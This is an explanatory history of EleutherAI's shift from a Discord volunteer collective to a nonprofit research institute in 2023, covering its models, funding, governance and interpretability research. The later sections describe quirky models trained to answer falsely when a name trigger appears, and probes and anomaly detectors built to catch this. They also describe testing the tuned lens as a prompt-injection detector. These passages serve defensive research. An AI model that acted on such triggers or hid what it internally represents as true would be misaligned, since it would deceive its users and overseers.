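# How EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in 2023

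## The volunteer collective and why it stalled, 2020 to mid-2022

EleutherAI is an American nonprofit research institute that builds and studies large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It began in July 2020 as an unincorporated volunteer collective on Discord, a chat platform. On 2 March 2023, it announced a nonprofit with paid staff, the EleutherAI Institute, and said it would put less effort into training ever larger models and more into understanding how models work.

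According to EleutherAI's own history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the collective to replicate GPT-3 in the open. GPT-3 was a language model that OpenAI had described in a paper a few weeks earlier. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. OpenAI kept these private, though it let some outsiders send the model text and get text back. Stella Biderman, an early member who later ran the institute, wrote in a statement to the US Senate that the founders thought keeping the parameters private held back research on the technology's "capabilities, limitations, and biases". They wanted an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

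Nobody involved seems to have expected much. Leahy joked on someone else's Discord server about training a model of that size, and another member replied that they should actually do it. A year later, EleutherAI (2021) attributed the project to the pandemic and having nothing better to do. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning.

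Still, Leahy made a serious argument for the project in a podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*. Training a large model is very expensive, but experimenting on a finished one costs orders of magnitude less. If one group paid to train a model once and gave it away, academics and safety researchers with little money could do research they otherwise couldn't. The main obstacle was compute, the processor time needed to train or run a model. Data was tedious to collect but available, and the engineering was hard but getting easier.

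### Models on donated hardware

At the end of December 2020, the collective published its first major release, the Pile, a dataset of about 800 gigabytes of text for training language models. GPT-Neo followed on 21 March 2021 in two sizes, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J, with 6 billion, came out in June 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, on 9 February 2022.

According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by five members about how the collective worked, each of these models was the largest public English-language model of its type when it appeared. That ranking leaves out an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM, which was public earlier but did worse than much smaller models. The collective fell well short of its original goal. GPT-J performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size, but GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model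 the volunteers finished, had roughly a ninth of the full GPT-3's parameters.

OpenAI had not released its training data either, which is why the Pile came first. The volunteers filtered a large public scrape of the web and added curated collections, among them Wikipedia, biomedical papers, and preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science. The result leaned towards technical writing and away from social media. (Its contents later led to copyright disputes.)

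The first compute came from Google, whose TPU Research Cloud gives academics free use of TPUs, the company's own chips for machine learning. Leahy still had an allocation from an earlier attempt to reproduce GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The chips were painful to program because the volunteers had to use an obscure and badly documented software library. They trained both GPT-Neo and GPT-J on these chips.

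The collective gained a second supplier the day after the Pile's paper went online. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out graphics processors (GPUs), agreed to provide enough of them to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, Biderman told the server, the collective would thank the company "very loudly", try to compress the model to make it cheaper to run, and publish the parameters for anyone to use. Neither side would pay the other. The collective had already planned to work on compression and publish the parameters, so under these terms it was giving up almost nothing.

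CoreWeave also benefited from the barter. Leahy said in the podcast that, as part of the deal, the volunteers helped test and debug new hardware. They spent two weeks getting the network between the machines to work properly. CoreWeave also used the resulting model commercially. A week before the public could download GPT-NeoX-20B, the company and a partner firm, Anlatan, were already offering access to it through a new service, goose.ai.

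Relying on free hardware meant waiting for it. A global GPU shortage delayed GPT-NeoX for much of 2021, and when the cluster was ready, the volunteers were in such a hurry that they forgot to plan for storage. They wanted to keep every checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in its training, so that researchers could later study learning dynamics, or how a model's abilities and internal structure change as it trains. The disk was too small to hold them all, so someone had to move files to other storage by hand every so often. EleutherAI recalled in a later retrospective that more than once everyone forgot and the run crashed.

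Luck partly made up for this. The team had planned to release the model at the end of 2021, but it was still improving after one full pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens, so they continued training to 400 billion. That is 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that researchers at Google's DeepMind recommended a few months later in a well-known paper on how to allocate training compute.

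The collective promised its partly trained checkpoints to anyone who asked. This kind of access was supposed to make open models valuable to researchers, but by the time of the retrospective the collective had received "zero serious requests". Perhaps having to ask put people off.

### Research in public view

Phang and colleagues called the collective's way of working "science in the open" to distinguish it from ordinary open science, which means publishing papers, code and data once the work is done. The collective did the work itself in public, including the planning and the failures.

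The collective did everything in text channels on its Discord server, some for general discussion and some for particular projects. Anyone could join and read nearly all of them. There was no formal membership, so people belonged if they said they did. A project usually started when a new paper or an earlier result raised a question that somebody wanted to answer. That person ran the first experiments alone and, if the results interested others, recruited volunteers from the server. Once the project had a clear scope, its members could ask for a share of the donated compute and perhaps their own channel, where other people followed the progress and sometimes helped.

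Phang and colleagues thought this had worked very well. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal and comes from their own group, but some of it is specific. They had seen people with little background in computer science become core contributors or project leaders within weeks. Members shared negative results and partly supported guesses that rarely get published. The collective was also unusually open, even among groups with similar ideals. BigScience, a large collaboration that also trained a public language model, coordinated its work on an invitation-only Slack, and LAION, which builds open datasets, did much of its research on a second, private server.

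They also listed real drawbacks. Outsiders could take an idea from a public channel and publish it first without credit, a risk the authors accepted in order to work openly. Nobody could vet every conversation for information that might do harm. Volunteers who had been keen on a project would slowly do less and deliver late or not at all. They had no pay or contract, so there was little anyone could do about it.

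### The charge of capabilities research

From the start, the collective's agenda included alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. Members ran reading groups on the subject and kept a section of the server for it. But some people in the alignment field thought the collective was doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer or better understood.

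For this reason, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-run future, reportedly rejected Leahy's application for money for EleutherAI. Oliver Habryka, a member of the fund, described the decision in an April 2023 email to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. He later reproduced the email in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, an online dialogue with a former employee of Leahy's next organisation, Conjecture. Habryka wrote that the fund had answered that the work "mostly seemed like capabilities-research", but that it would be interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research.

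Habryka also accused Leahy of spreading a false story within EleutherAI about the refusal. In that story, the refusal came from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, which supposedly had no interest in such early, exploratory alignment research. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had never evaluated an application from EleutherAI.

This is only Habryka's side of the story, told while explaining a distrust of Conjecture, so it needs some caution. Leahy does not seem to have answered it publicly. The closest thing to a reply predates the email and concerns a different request, for money for the company. In *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a question thread that Leahy's colleague adamShimi opened on the forum LessWrong, Leahy wrote that Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund came with far more hurdles and "strings attached" than venture capitalists did. Leahy also acknowledged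 there that people had raised concerns about the founders' history with EleutherAI, which is consistent with Habryka's account of how some funders saw the group.

By mid-2021 the collective had already defended releasing large models in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which rested on the claim that some safety research is possible only with full access to such a model. The main example was interpretability, research on what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. The post also argued that models of GPT-3's size were evidently safe enough to release, since GPT-3 had been in use without catastrophe, and that studying them now was better than waiting for dangerous ones. The collective said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do.

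The other main argument was that withholding a copy of GPT-3 would achieve very little. The post said more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published its paper and showed that simply scaling up a known design worked. Any well-funded company or government could now do the same, and several already had. If volunteers could do it in their spare time, keeping the technology from bad actors was hopeless.

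The strength of this argument depends on how much know-how mattered beyond knowing that such a model was possible. Leahy's own recollection weakens the post's case. Leahy said in the podcast that in 2020 only a few dozen people in the world really knew how to build these models, and all of them worked at large corporations. If that is right, EleutherAI was spreading scarce knowledge when it published working training code, a ready-made dataset and a running record of its mistakes. But the collective was not the only source, and Leahy gave Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook most of the credit for making the engineering easier. Leahy also conceded that some downstream effects of EleutherAI "may not have been a good idea".

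The benefits were hard to demonstrate. In a LessWrong discussion, *How harmful are improvements in AI*, a member of the collective said the best outcome would be if research on its models produced alignment techniques that still worked on AI far beyond human ability. A critic in the discussion agreed that an open model helps safety research, but neither could weigh that help against how much the model might speed up AI development. The Long-Term Future Fund reportedly offered to pay for the alignment work but not the model-building, which would have avoided the need for that comparison.

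### The lull of 2022

After the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, the collective went quiet. In its retrospective, EleutherAI calls April to July 2022 its "identity crisis" and says members sometimes wondered whether the group was finished. It gives the departure of the group's leaders for new employers as the main cause. Meanwhile, the members who stayed active put most of their time into projects run by other organisations. The drop in activity on the server gave people less reason to work there, so more of them moved to projects elsewhere and activity fell further.

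The collective was very vulnerable to this kind of loop because it had no salaries, contracts or formal membership to keep people from leaving. It could offer them the chance to be around others doing cutting-edge research, but each departure reduced that appeal.

Leahy and Black went to Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London that they founded with Gabriel Alfour. It launched in March 2022, a month after the collective released GPT-NeoX-20B, its largest model. In its public introduction on 8 April, Conjecture (2022) described its founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni. They had been preparing the company for nearly a year by then, so two of the collective's three founders were planning it while GPT-NeoX-20B was still in training. Nat Friedman, the former GitHub chief executive, invested in Conjecture and had also supported the collective.

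Conjecture kept its research private unless it decided to publish, reversing the collective's most distinctive habit. Leahy wrote in the LessWrong thread in April 2022 that EleutherAI was "unaffected and will continue working open source". This accurately described the policy, and Leahy did not formally step down from EleutherAI until March 2023, a year after Conjecture's launch. But as a prediction, the statement proved wrong almost immediately.

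Gao, the third founder, joined OpenAI to work on alignment, and Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J, went there to research language models. Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, hired most of the people who had worked on turning text into pictures, which had been one of the most active parts of the server. Louis Castricato set up CarperAI in the spring of 2022 to build open tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Biderman stayed but spent much of mid-2022 on BigScience. EleutherAI itself led almost no research in those months beyond a paper on an image-generation method its members had invented a year earlier.

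This was not a complete loss. Gao still joined alignment discussions on the server, some of the image researchers kept collaborating with members, and Biderman met several of the institute's later contributors through BigScience. Accounts also differ on which groups belonged to the collective. A 2022 paper by Phang and colleagues, including Castricato, describes CarperAI as a lab within EleutherAI, while the retrospective lists it among the organisations that drew people away. The paper does not mention the lull. It describes a thriving community that has some trouble keeping its volunteers committed, which was true of the previous two years but is hard to reconcile with the lack of activity that spring.

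Leahy said he left because "you can't really get people to do boring things" without paying them. Training a large model involves a lot of boring work, such as cleaning data, fixing bugs, and moving checkpoints before the disk fills up. Leahy has said that volunteers put up with more of it during the lockdowns, when they had little else to do, and much less once they had jobs and social lives to go back to.

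Biderman reached a similar conclusion by looking at the labour market, and argued that the collective was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. This probably explains more of the timing than boredom does, since there had been dull work from the beginning, while the job offers grew with every model the volunteers released. Both explanations come from people who had founded, or were about to found, organisations with paid staff, so they had some reason to think the volunteer model was finished. But the list of departures supports both explanations, because nearly everyone on it left for a paid job doing much the same work.

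In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing after four years and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

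## The reorganisation and the March 2023 announcement

By the summer of 2022, Biderman had decided that EleutherAI could not survive on volunteers. The group was too unstructured, and the people it trained kept leaving for paid jobs. Companies had also offered Biderman jobs. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, she didn't think it would be right to stop working on open-source AI, so she spent the summer quietly planning to turn the group into a nonprofit research institute.

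Salaries were only part of the plan. Biderman thought the main problem was that too little research was happening on the Discord server. Even members who never joined a project had come to the server to be near the people who did. So she set out to bring some visible research back to it before there was an institute to pay for the work.

### Restarting work on the server

Biderman began with her own project, Pythia, a set of language models built for studying how models change during training, and opened a public channel for it. She also persuaded two other researchers to run projects on the server. Aran Komatsuzaki tried to improve T5, an older Google language model, with techniques developed for models like GPT-3, and Katherine Crowson ran a project on image generation.

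Next, she helped current and former core contributors find money to work on EleutherAI part-time, a modest goal since no one had to give up another job. Much of the revival depended on Stability AI, whose support EleutherAI calls "critical", though it gives no figures. Stability AI had hired away most of the server's image researchers earlier that year.

The plan seems to have worked. The interpretability channel soon became so crowded that the group had to add a new section to the server, and by the time of the retrospective nearly a dozen people were working on papers in that area. One of them, Nora Belrose, who later became the institute's lead researcher, had joined after a friend described the research in the Pythia channel. Biderman had hoped visible work would attract people in this way. But the projects, the part-time pay and Stability's help all came within a few months, so it is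 hard to say which mattered most.

The last step was to incorporate. Wiggers (2023) reported in the TechCrunch article *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* that talks about a nonprofit started around the time the group was approached by Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models. According to the retrospective, Biderman was planning a nonprofit some months earlier, so perhaps she had the idea first and found a willing funder later.

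Biderman told Wiggers that a formal organisation could hire full-time staff and take on longer projects than volunteers could manage. She called choosing a nonprofit "a no-brainer" given the group's focus on research and open source. Purohit told The NonProfit Times by email that a nonprofit would be "more on brand" than a company. Nonprofit status also allowed the group to take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI.

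### The announcement of 2 March 2023

EleutherAI announced the institute at the end of a blog post about its previous eighteen months. The post described the organisations that had grown out of the Discord server and presented the EleutherAI institute as the newest of them.

In those eighteen months, members had written 28 papers, trained dozens of models and released ten codebases, even though the group had wondered a few months earlier whether it was finished. The total includes research that other organisations led. Of the five papers that EleutherAI highlighted, one was a BigScience project, and EleutherAI described its part in another, on predicting protein structure, as minor.

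Three long-time contributors would run the institute. Biderman, who posted the news on Reddit as StellaAthena, listed herself as executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner as head of alignment, and Shivanshu Purohit as head of engineering.

In the same post, Leahy wrote that he and Black were formally stepping down to concentrate on Conjecture, and that he was handing "full control and responsibility" for EleutherAI to trusted friends. He wrote that AI was advancing rapidly while the alignment problem was "still far from being solved".

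EleutherAI said Leahy would remain involved as a member of its board of directors, along with Colin Raffel, a machine learning researcher at the University of North Carolina whom Biderman had met through BigScience. The NonProfit Times described Leahy's seat as one on a board of advisers, which would normally have less power. It is unclear whether he ever took the seat. The institute's tax filing for 2024, republished on the website Siviq, lists Biderman, Raffel and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, as its three voting board members.

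EleutherAI kept its server open when it became an institute. It said it had no intention of restricting access or hiding its research, and repeated Biderman's comparison to a research institute with open doors, where anyone could wander in, listen to meetings and join the conversation. When a newcomer on Reddit worried that a server with more than 20,000 members would be too big to collaborate on, Eric Hallahan, another EleutherAI member, answered that most of the work happened in text, at whatever hours suited people, and that nobody had to devote huge amounts of time to it.

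EleutherAI also posted the announcement on LessWrong, with a promise to start more alignment and interpretability projects in 2023 and become much more involved with other alignment researchers. Some LessWrong readers had long suspected the group of doing capabilities research.

### The donors

Biderman thanked six donors: Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Nat Friedman, the GPU rental company Lambda Labs and the design software company Canva. Phang and colleagues had already thanked all but Hugging Face and Canva in October 2022, for help that included money and compute.

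There is only partial information about what each of them gave:

- Stability AI donated time on its cluster at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, for research on language models. Purohit's email suggests that it gave money as well.
- Hugging Face gave money, again according to Purohit.
- CoreWeave's known contribution was the GPUs from its earlier barter with the collective.
- For Friedman, Lambda Labs and Canva, EleutherAI did not say whether the gift was cash, compute or both.

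The announcement did not state how much any backer contributed. Analytics India Magazine also listed Google's TPU Research Cloud, which had provided the collective's first chips, as a backer.

### Who employed the twenty researchers

In the announcement, EleutherAI wrote that "over twenty of our regular contributors are now working full-time doing research". This directly followed the news that it was forming an institute, so a reader could easily misread it to mean that the institute was paying them.

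The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported that 20 scientists could now work full-time for EleutherAI. The NonProfit Times wrote that the institute would allow more than 20 contributors to work full-time on their research. But EleutherAI had said only that these people already had full-time research jobs. It hadn't said who employed them or whether their jobs consisted of EleutherAI projects.

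Biderman also worked at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large American consulting firm and government contractor. Wiggers introduced her as an AI researcher there. Two months later, in the podcast interview *How EleutherAI Trains and Releases LLMs*, Biewald (2023) still listed her as a lead scientist at the firm, alongside her EleutherAI title.

The tax filing also suggests that the institute had fewer than twenty employees. The institute spent about $1.18 million on pay and benefits in 2023, which would be $59,000 each for twenty people. In 2024 it spent an average of $130,000 on each of its 15 employees. Unless pay more than doubled in a year, the institute must have had far fewer than twenty full-time staff in 2023.

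It is unclear who employed the others. As a guess, some may have worked at Stability AI and others at CarperAI, which had 13 full-time staff around then and which some members counted as part of EleutherAI.

### Why it would put less effort into training models

EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers needed to work directly with systems like GPT-3 and had no other way to do so. In 2020, the largest public model of the same kind had 1.5 billion parameters. By the end of 2022, other organisations were releasing large models, so EleutherAI argued that it could leave that job to them and turn to the research on interpretability, alignment and learning dynamics that it had wanted the models for.

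The claim about other organisations is easy to support. GPT-NeoX-20B went from first place among public language models in February 2022 to a three-way tie for sixth by the end of the year, when the largest was the size of the original GPT-3. So the public GPT-3 that the collective had set out to build now existed, and somebody else had built it. (Some EleutherAI members had helped with BLOOM, BigScience's attempt at such a model.)

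EleutherAI claimed some credit for this change. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that researchers at other labs now found it easier to persuade their executives to release work openly, because the executives could see the good publicity EleutherAI got from doing so. The claim is plausible, but Purohit offered no examples.

The retrospective goes further and says that studying the models "was always the plan", which is partly true. When the collective defended releasing large models in 2021, its main example of their value was interpretability research. But the project started with a joke about copying GPT-3, and Biderman acknowledged on Reddit that the group had once focused "almost exclusively" on training models.

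Money must have mattered too. According to Wiggers, the group had shelved its plan for a model of GPT-3's size for technical and funding reasons. Biderman said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) that EleutherAI no longer tried to build the largest open models because other people were doing it. Those people had far bigger budgets. The Chronicle put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million, well above the institute's total spending in 2024. Donated compute could have covered some of that, but even if no one else had released such a model, the institute would have struggled to make one.

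The departures of 2022 are a less convincing explanation. Several people who knew how to train large models had left, but so had many of the group's alignment researchers. EleutherAI admitted that this left it badly placed to do alignment research other than interpretability. If it had chosen its work to suit the skills of those who remained, it would have had little reason to promise more alignment work.

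The institute intended to keep training models. Biderman told Wiggers that EleutherAI had mostly worked on large language models similar to ChatGPT and "will likely continue to do so", while putting more resources into ethics, interpretability and alignment. When a Reddit user asked whether the group had given up on large language models, she said it had not. Hallahan added that it would train its own when there was a clear research reason, and that people should expect models designed for particular studies rather than for general use.

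EleutherAI had already built Pythia for a particular kind of research, even though plenty of public models existed. The Decoder therefore overstated the change when it said the researchers would turn to other areas instead of developing new models. EleutherAI now says on its website that its focus "broadened", which is closer to what Biderman and Hallahan said at the time.

### Could companies pay for it without influencing it?

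Five of the six donors were companies, and Wiggers asked whether they might influence the research. Stability AI and Hugging Face had both raised a lot of venture capital and would eventually have to make money for their investors. Wiggers also cited a study that found a correlation between donations and whether nonprofits speak up about proposed government rules.

Biderman replied that EleutherAI did not develop models "at the behest of commercial entities". She also thought having several sponsors made it more independent. She said it would have been a much bigger potential problem if a single technology company had paid for everything.

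This is a good answer to the worry that one donor might threaten to withdraw its money unless it got its way, but a weaker one where the donors want the same thing. Hugging Face distributes open models, Stability AI made them, and CoreWeave and Lambda Labs rent out the hardware that people use to run them, so all four stood to gain if open-weight models became more popular. That shared interest could matter even if none of them gave the institute any instructions, because they could choose to support a group that already agreed with them. EleutherAI favoured open models before any of these companies gave it anything, so the donations did not create that view, though they might make it harder to abandon.

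Mostaque's place on the board also complicates Biderman's answer. The 2024 filing does not show when he joined. Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, reported that he resigned as Stability's chief executive in March 2024, so he may have joined only after he stopped running the company. If he joined earlier, the head of a major donor held one of the board's three votes. The institute's conflict-of-interest policy barred board members from voting on matters in which they had a conflict, and the institute counted two of its three voting members as independent.

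Some people feared instead that EleutherAI would follow OpenAI, which also began as a nonprofit but set up a profit-making company in 2019 to raise the money it needed. One Reddit user congratulated Biderman and looked forward to EleutherAI's first $10 billion investment from a big technology company. Biderman later told the Chronicle that foundations regularly asked how they could know she wouldn't "pull an OpenAI". She said she had turned down a prominent venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if the institute gave up its charitable status. Her account seems to be the only evidence for this, but it is more reassuring than anything she could have said in 2023, when the institute had not yet had a chance to refuse that kind of money.

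### Does openness help or harm safety?

The other dispute was about whether a group worried about dangerous AI should publish everything it learns. Belrose defended openness in a comment for the retrospective. She called EleutherAI "by far the most transparent organization working on AI interpretability and alignment" and complained that too many people concerned with alignment thought open models and open publishing were bad for the world. She said they worried that openness might hasten the arrival of AI that matches human abilities or let dangerous advances reach the wrong people. She understood this view but disagreed with it "pretty strongly".

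Belrose described her own experience rather than answering either point directly. She had found the group through its public research and then, with its compute and volunteers, had done a lot of work that she "definitely couldn't have done otherwise". Her experience shows that openness can bring new people into safety research, but not that this benefit outweighs the risk.

Leahy and Black had taken the opposite approach at Conjecture, which kept its research private by default. The retrospective jokes that Leahy wanted an organisation where he could legally force employees not to share "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread. The serious argument for this policy is that publication can't be undone, and a discovery about how a model works may also help someone build a more powerful one. If it is hard to tell in advance which results are dangerous, it makes sense to keep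 them private until somebody has checked, since the lab can still publish them later.

This is especially awkward for EleutherAI because it does its research in public. An ordinary open lab can review a paper before releasing it, but at EleutherAI that review would often come too late. The group thought carefully about its major releases, according to Phang and colleagues, but relied on members to share information responsibly in everyday conversations.

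The new research plan reduced the problem without removing it. A paper explaining a model that anyone can already download probably reveals less than releasing a new, larger model would. But interpretability research could still lead to ways to make models more capable, and the institute had promised to keep doing that research in public.

Biderman's case for openness was mainly about who gets to study AI. She told the Chronicle that if people were worried about what these systems could do and how they might affect society, she did not want the developers "to control who can do what studies". In her statement to the Senate, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she also warned of a trend towards "secrecy and privatization" in AI research. Her argument is stronger than Belrose's because she explains what would be lost if research stayed private: outsiders would have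 to trust a company's own account of its models. But it applies best to models that companies already use or sell, and it is less clear why a safety group should have to publish a new technique that nobody else has discovered.

Biderman also doesn't seem to think faster progress in AI is safe. In an August 2026 podcast, quoted in Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Stella Biderman*, she said that if the goal were to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should be developing frontier AI models.

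## Interpretability and alignment research after the announcement

EleutherAI had begun to study models more closely before the institute existed. It released Pythia on 16 December 2022, eleven weeks before the announcement, and Belrose was already working on the tuned lens. These projects show that the shift was real, but the later work is a better test of whether the institute kept its promises, especially in alignment, where the departures of 2022 had left EleutherAI weak.

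### Pythia and learning dynamics

Researchers can't see how a language model changed during training by examining only the finished model. If it can recite a passage from its training data, they can't tell when it memorised the passage or whether it would have done so had the passage come earlier. Comparing it with a larger finished model doesn't help much if the larger one was also trained on different text.

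Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues removed most of these differences in *Pythia* (2023). They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, and then trained a second set on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. The team published 154 checkpoints of each model and tools for reconstructing exactly what text it had been trained on by any point.

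This allows researchers to compare sizes while keeping the data fixed, or to follow one model through its training. They can also go back to a checkpoint, change the text that comes next and run the rest of the training again. The authors did this with four of the models, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training. Gender stereotyping fell on a standard test, and the largest of the four went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. Nothing else had changed, so the pronouns must have caused the difference. (The authors had to adapt the test, which wasn't designed for this kind of model.)

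The researchers also studied memorisation. Several of them expected a model to memorise more of the text it encountered late in training, when it had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge. To test this, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly.

They were wrong, because memorised sequences were spread evenly through training. A Poisson process, which describes random events that occur at a constant average rate, fitted the data very well. A developer therefore can't stop a model from memorising private text by moving it to the beginning or end of training. The researchers still suggested putting such text at the beginning, so that the developer could spot the problem before paying for the whole run. They chose the 32-token cutoff "largely arbitrarily", so another definition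 of memorisation might give a different answer.

Models answer questions better when the relevant terms appear often in their training data. In the Pythia models, this link emerged only after about 45% of training, and mostly in those with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

Pythia was clearly EleutherAI's own work, although Stability AI provided the compute for training. Ten of the thirteen authors listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. Purohit, the institute's head of engineering, also listed Stability AI, which supports the guess that some of the institute's "full-time" contributors worked there.

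Pythia's main limitation is the size of its models. The largest is smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B and tiny by 2026 standards, so its learning dynamics may differ from those of the models people now use. But Pythia fixed an earlier mistake by letting anyone download its partly trained checkpoints. People had to ask for GPT-NeoX-20B's, and nobody seriously did. EleutherAI counted two papers citing the Pythia models within a week.

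### The tuned lens

Pythia follows a model across its training. The tuned lens follows a single prediction through the model's layers.

Each layer of a language model adds an adjustment to a long list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses a fixed matrix to convert the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In 2020, a researcher known as nostalgebraist applied that matrix to the hidden states from earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This method, called the "logit lens", worked fairly well on GPT-2 but badly on several later models, including EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. One possible reason is that early layers represent the same information in a different form from the last layer.

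Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]\,W_U$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the model's final matrix. The researchers fit only the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$, leaving the model unchanged. They choose the values that bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. A lens fitted to correct answers instead might learn things the model hasn't learned.

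Suppose, for example, that a model has only two tokens to choose from, "Paris" and "Rome", and that its hidden state has two numbers, which after the last layer are the scores for Paris and Rome. (This example leaves out the rescaling.) At some middle layer the state is (1, 2). The logit lens reads these numbers directly as the scores and gives Rome a probability of 73%. But if this layer stores the scores in reverse order and sets Paris one point too low, the tuned lens's fitted correction would swap the numbers to get (2, 1), then add (1, 0) to get (3, 1). The tuned lens then gives Paris a probability of 88%.

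On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did. It also seems to rely on information that the model uses. Erasing the parts of the hidden state that mattered most to the lens usually changed the model's output a lot too, with a correlation of 0.89 at one layer of a Pythia model.

The tuned lens's value for safety was less clear. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested it as a way to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that tell a model to ignore its task. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tuned lens scored close to 1 on five of nine tasks, but no higher than 0.81 on the others. A simpler method that examined one middle layer did at least as well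 on every task but one.

EleutherAI shares the credit for the tuned lens. Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Biderman devised it in early 2022, but work stalled when Ostrovsky started a company and the others were busy. Belrose finished it while also affiliated with FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit. Six of the paper's eight authors listed EleutherAI as an affiliation.

### Finding out what a model knows

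The tuned lens helps show what a model is about to output. For safety, it would be more useful to detect when a model's output contradicts what it represents internally as true, especially once models can answer questions that no person can check. Alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues deliberately trained models to give some wrong answers. They trained eight existing models, six from Pythia, separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a plausible but mistaken rule when the name Bob appeared. In one set, Bob's rule is to accept a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 23 = 45.

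The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's hidden state, to predict the right answer. The probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the real problem, in which people can check easy answers from a model they trust but need help with hard answers from one they don't trust.

They used the same 0.5-to-1 scale to measure how well the probes told true from false. On the hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, and one that had learned the truth from Alice's scored 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the change from easy to hard questions, the share recovered rose to 89%. An anomaly detector that had seen only Alice's easy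 questions could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, with scores of up to 0.95.

These results are impressive, but they depended on the method. In later layers, the probes sometimes copied Bob's mistakes instead of finding the truth. Two methods designed to work without labelled answers recovered only 54% of the gap, and did much worse when trained on all the questions instead of just the easy ones. That is a serious weakness, since their main attraction was that they didn't need labels. They also nearly failed on one model when the wording of the questions varied, while the best method that used labels did almost as well as before.

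The bigger doubt is that planted errors may not resemble real deception. Bob's mistakes serve no goal and come from simple rules that the researchers added in a brief round of extra training. A model that learned to deceive over a long period might store the truth in a form that is harder to read. The study can't rule this out, and one result gives a small hint of it. The best probe recovered 76% of the gap when the researchers made a lighter adjustment to a model, but 69% when they retrained all of its parameters.

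EleutherAI led this study, with two co-authors from the University of Washington. Others have since taken up the problem. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word with tools that included the logit lens. Methods that never looked inside the model also worked, so this test did not show that interpretability was necessary. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as earlier evidence, but trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows.

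### Who should get credit for sparse autoencoders?

Probes find concepts that a researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for concepts without choosing them first. Models seem to store more concepts than they have numbers in the hidden state, so each number takes part in many unrelated concepts. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the method, the autoencoder converts the hidden state $h$ into a much longer list $z$ and then tries to rebuild it:

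$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ to make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping nearly every entry of $z$ at zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry will stand for one concept that a person can recognise.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors, reported that sparse autoencoders found features that were easier to explain than those found by comparable methods, according to an automated test. The method also took far less compute than training the original model. Cunningham and the co-authors hoped that researchers might one day list all of a model's features and use the list to guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone, but they presented this as a distant ambition.

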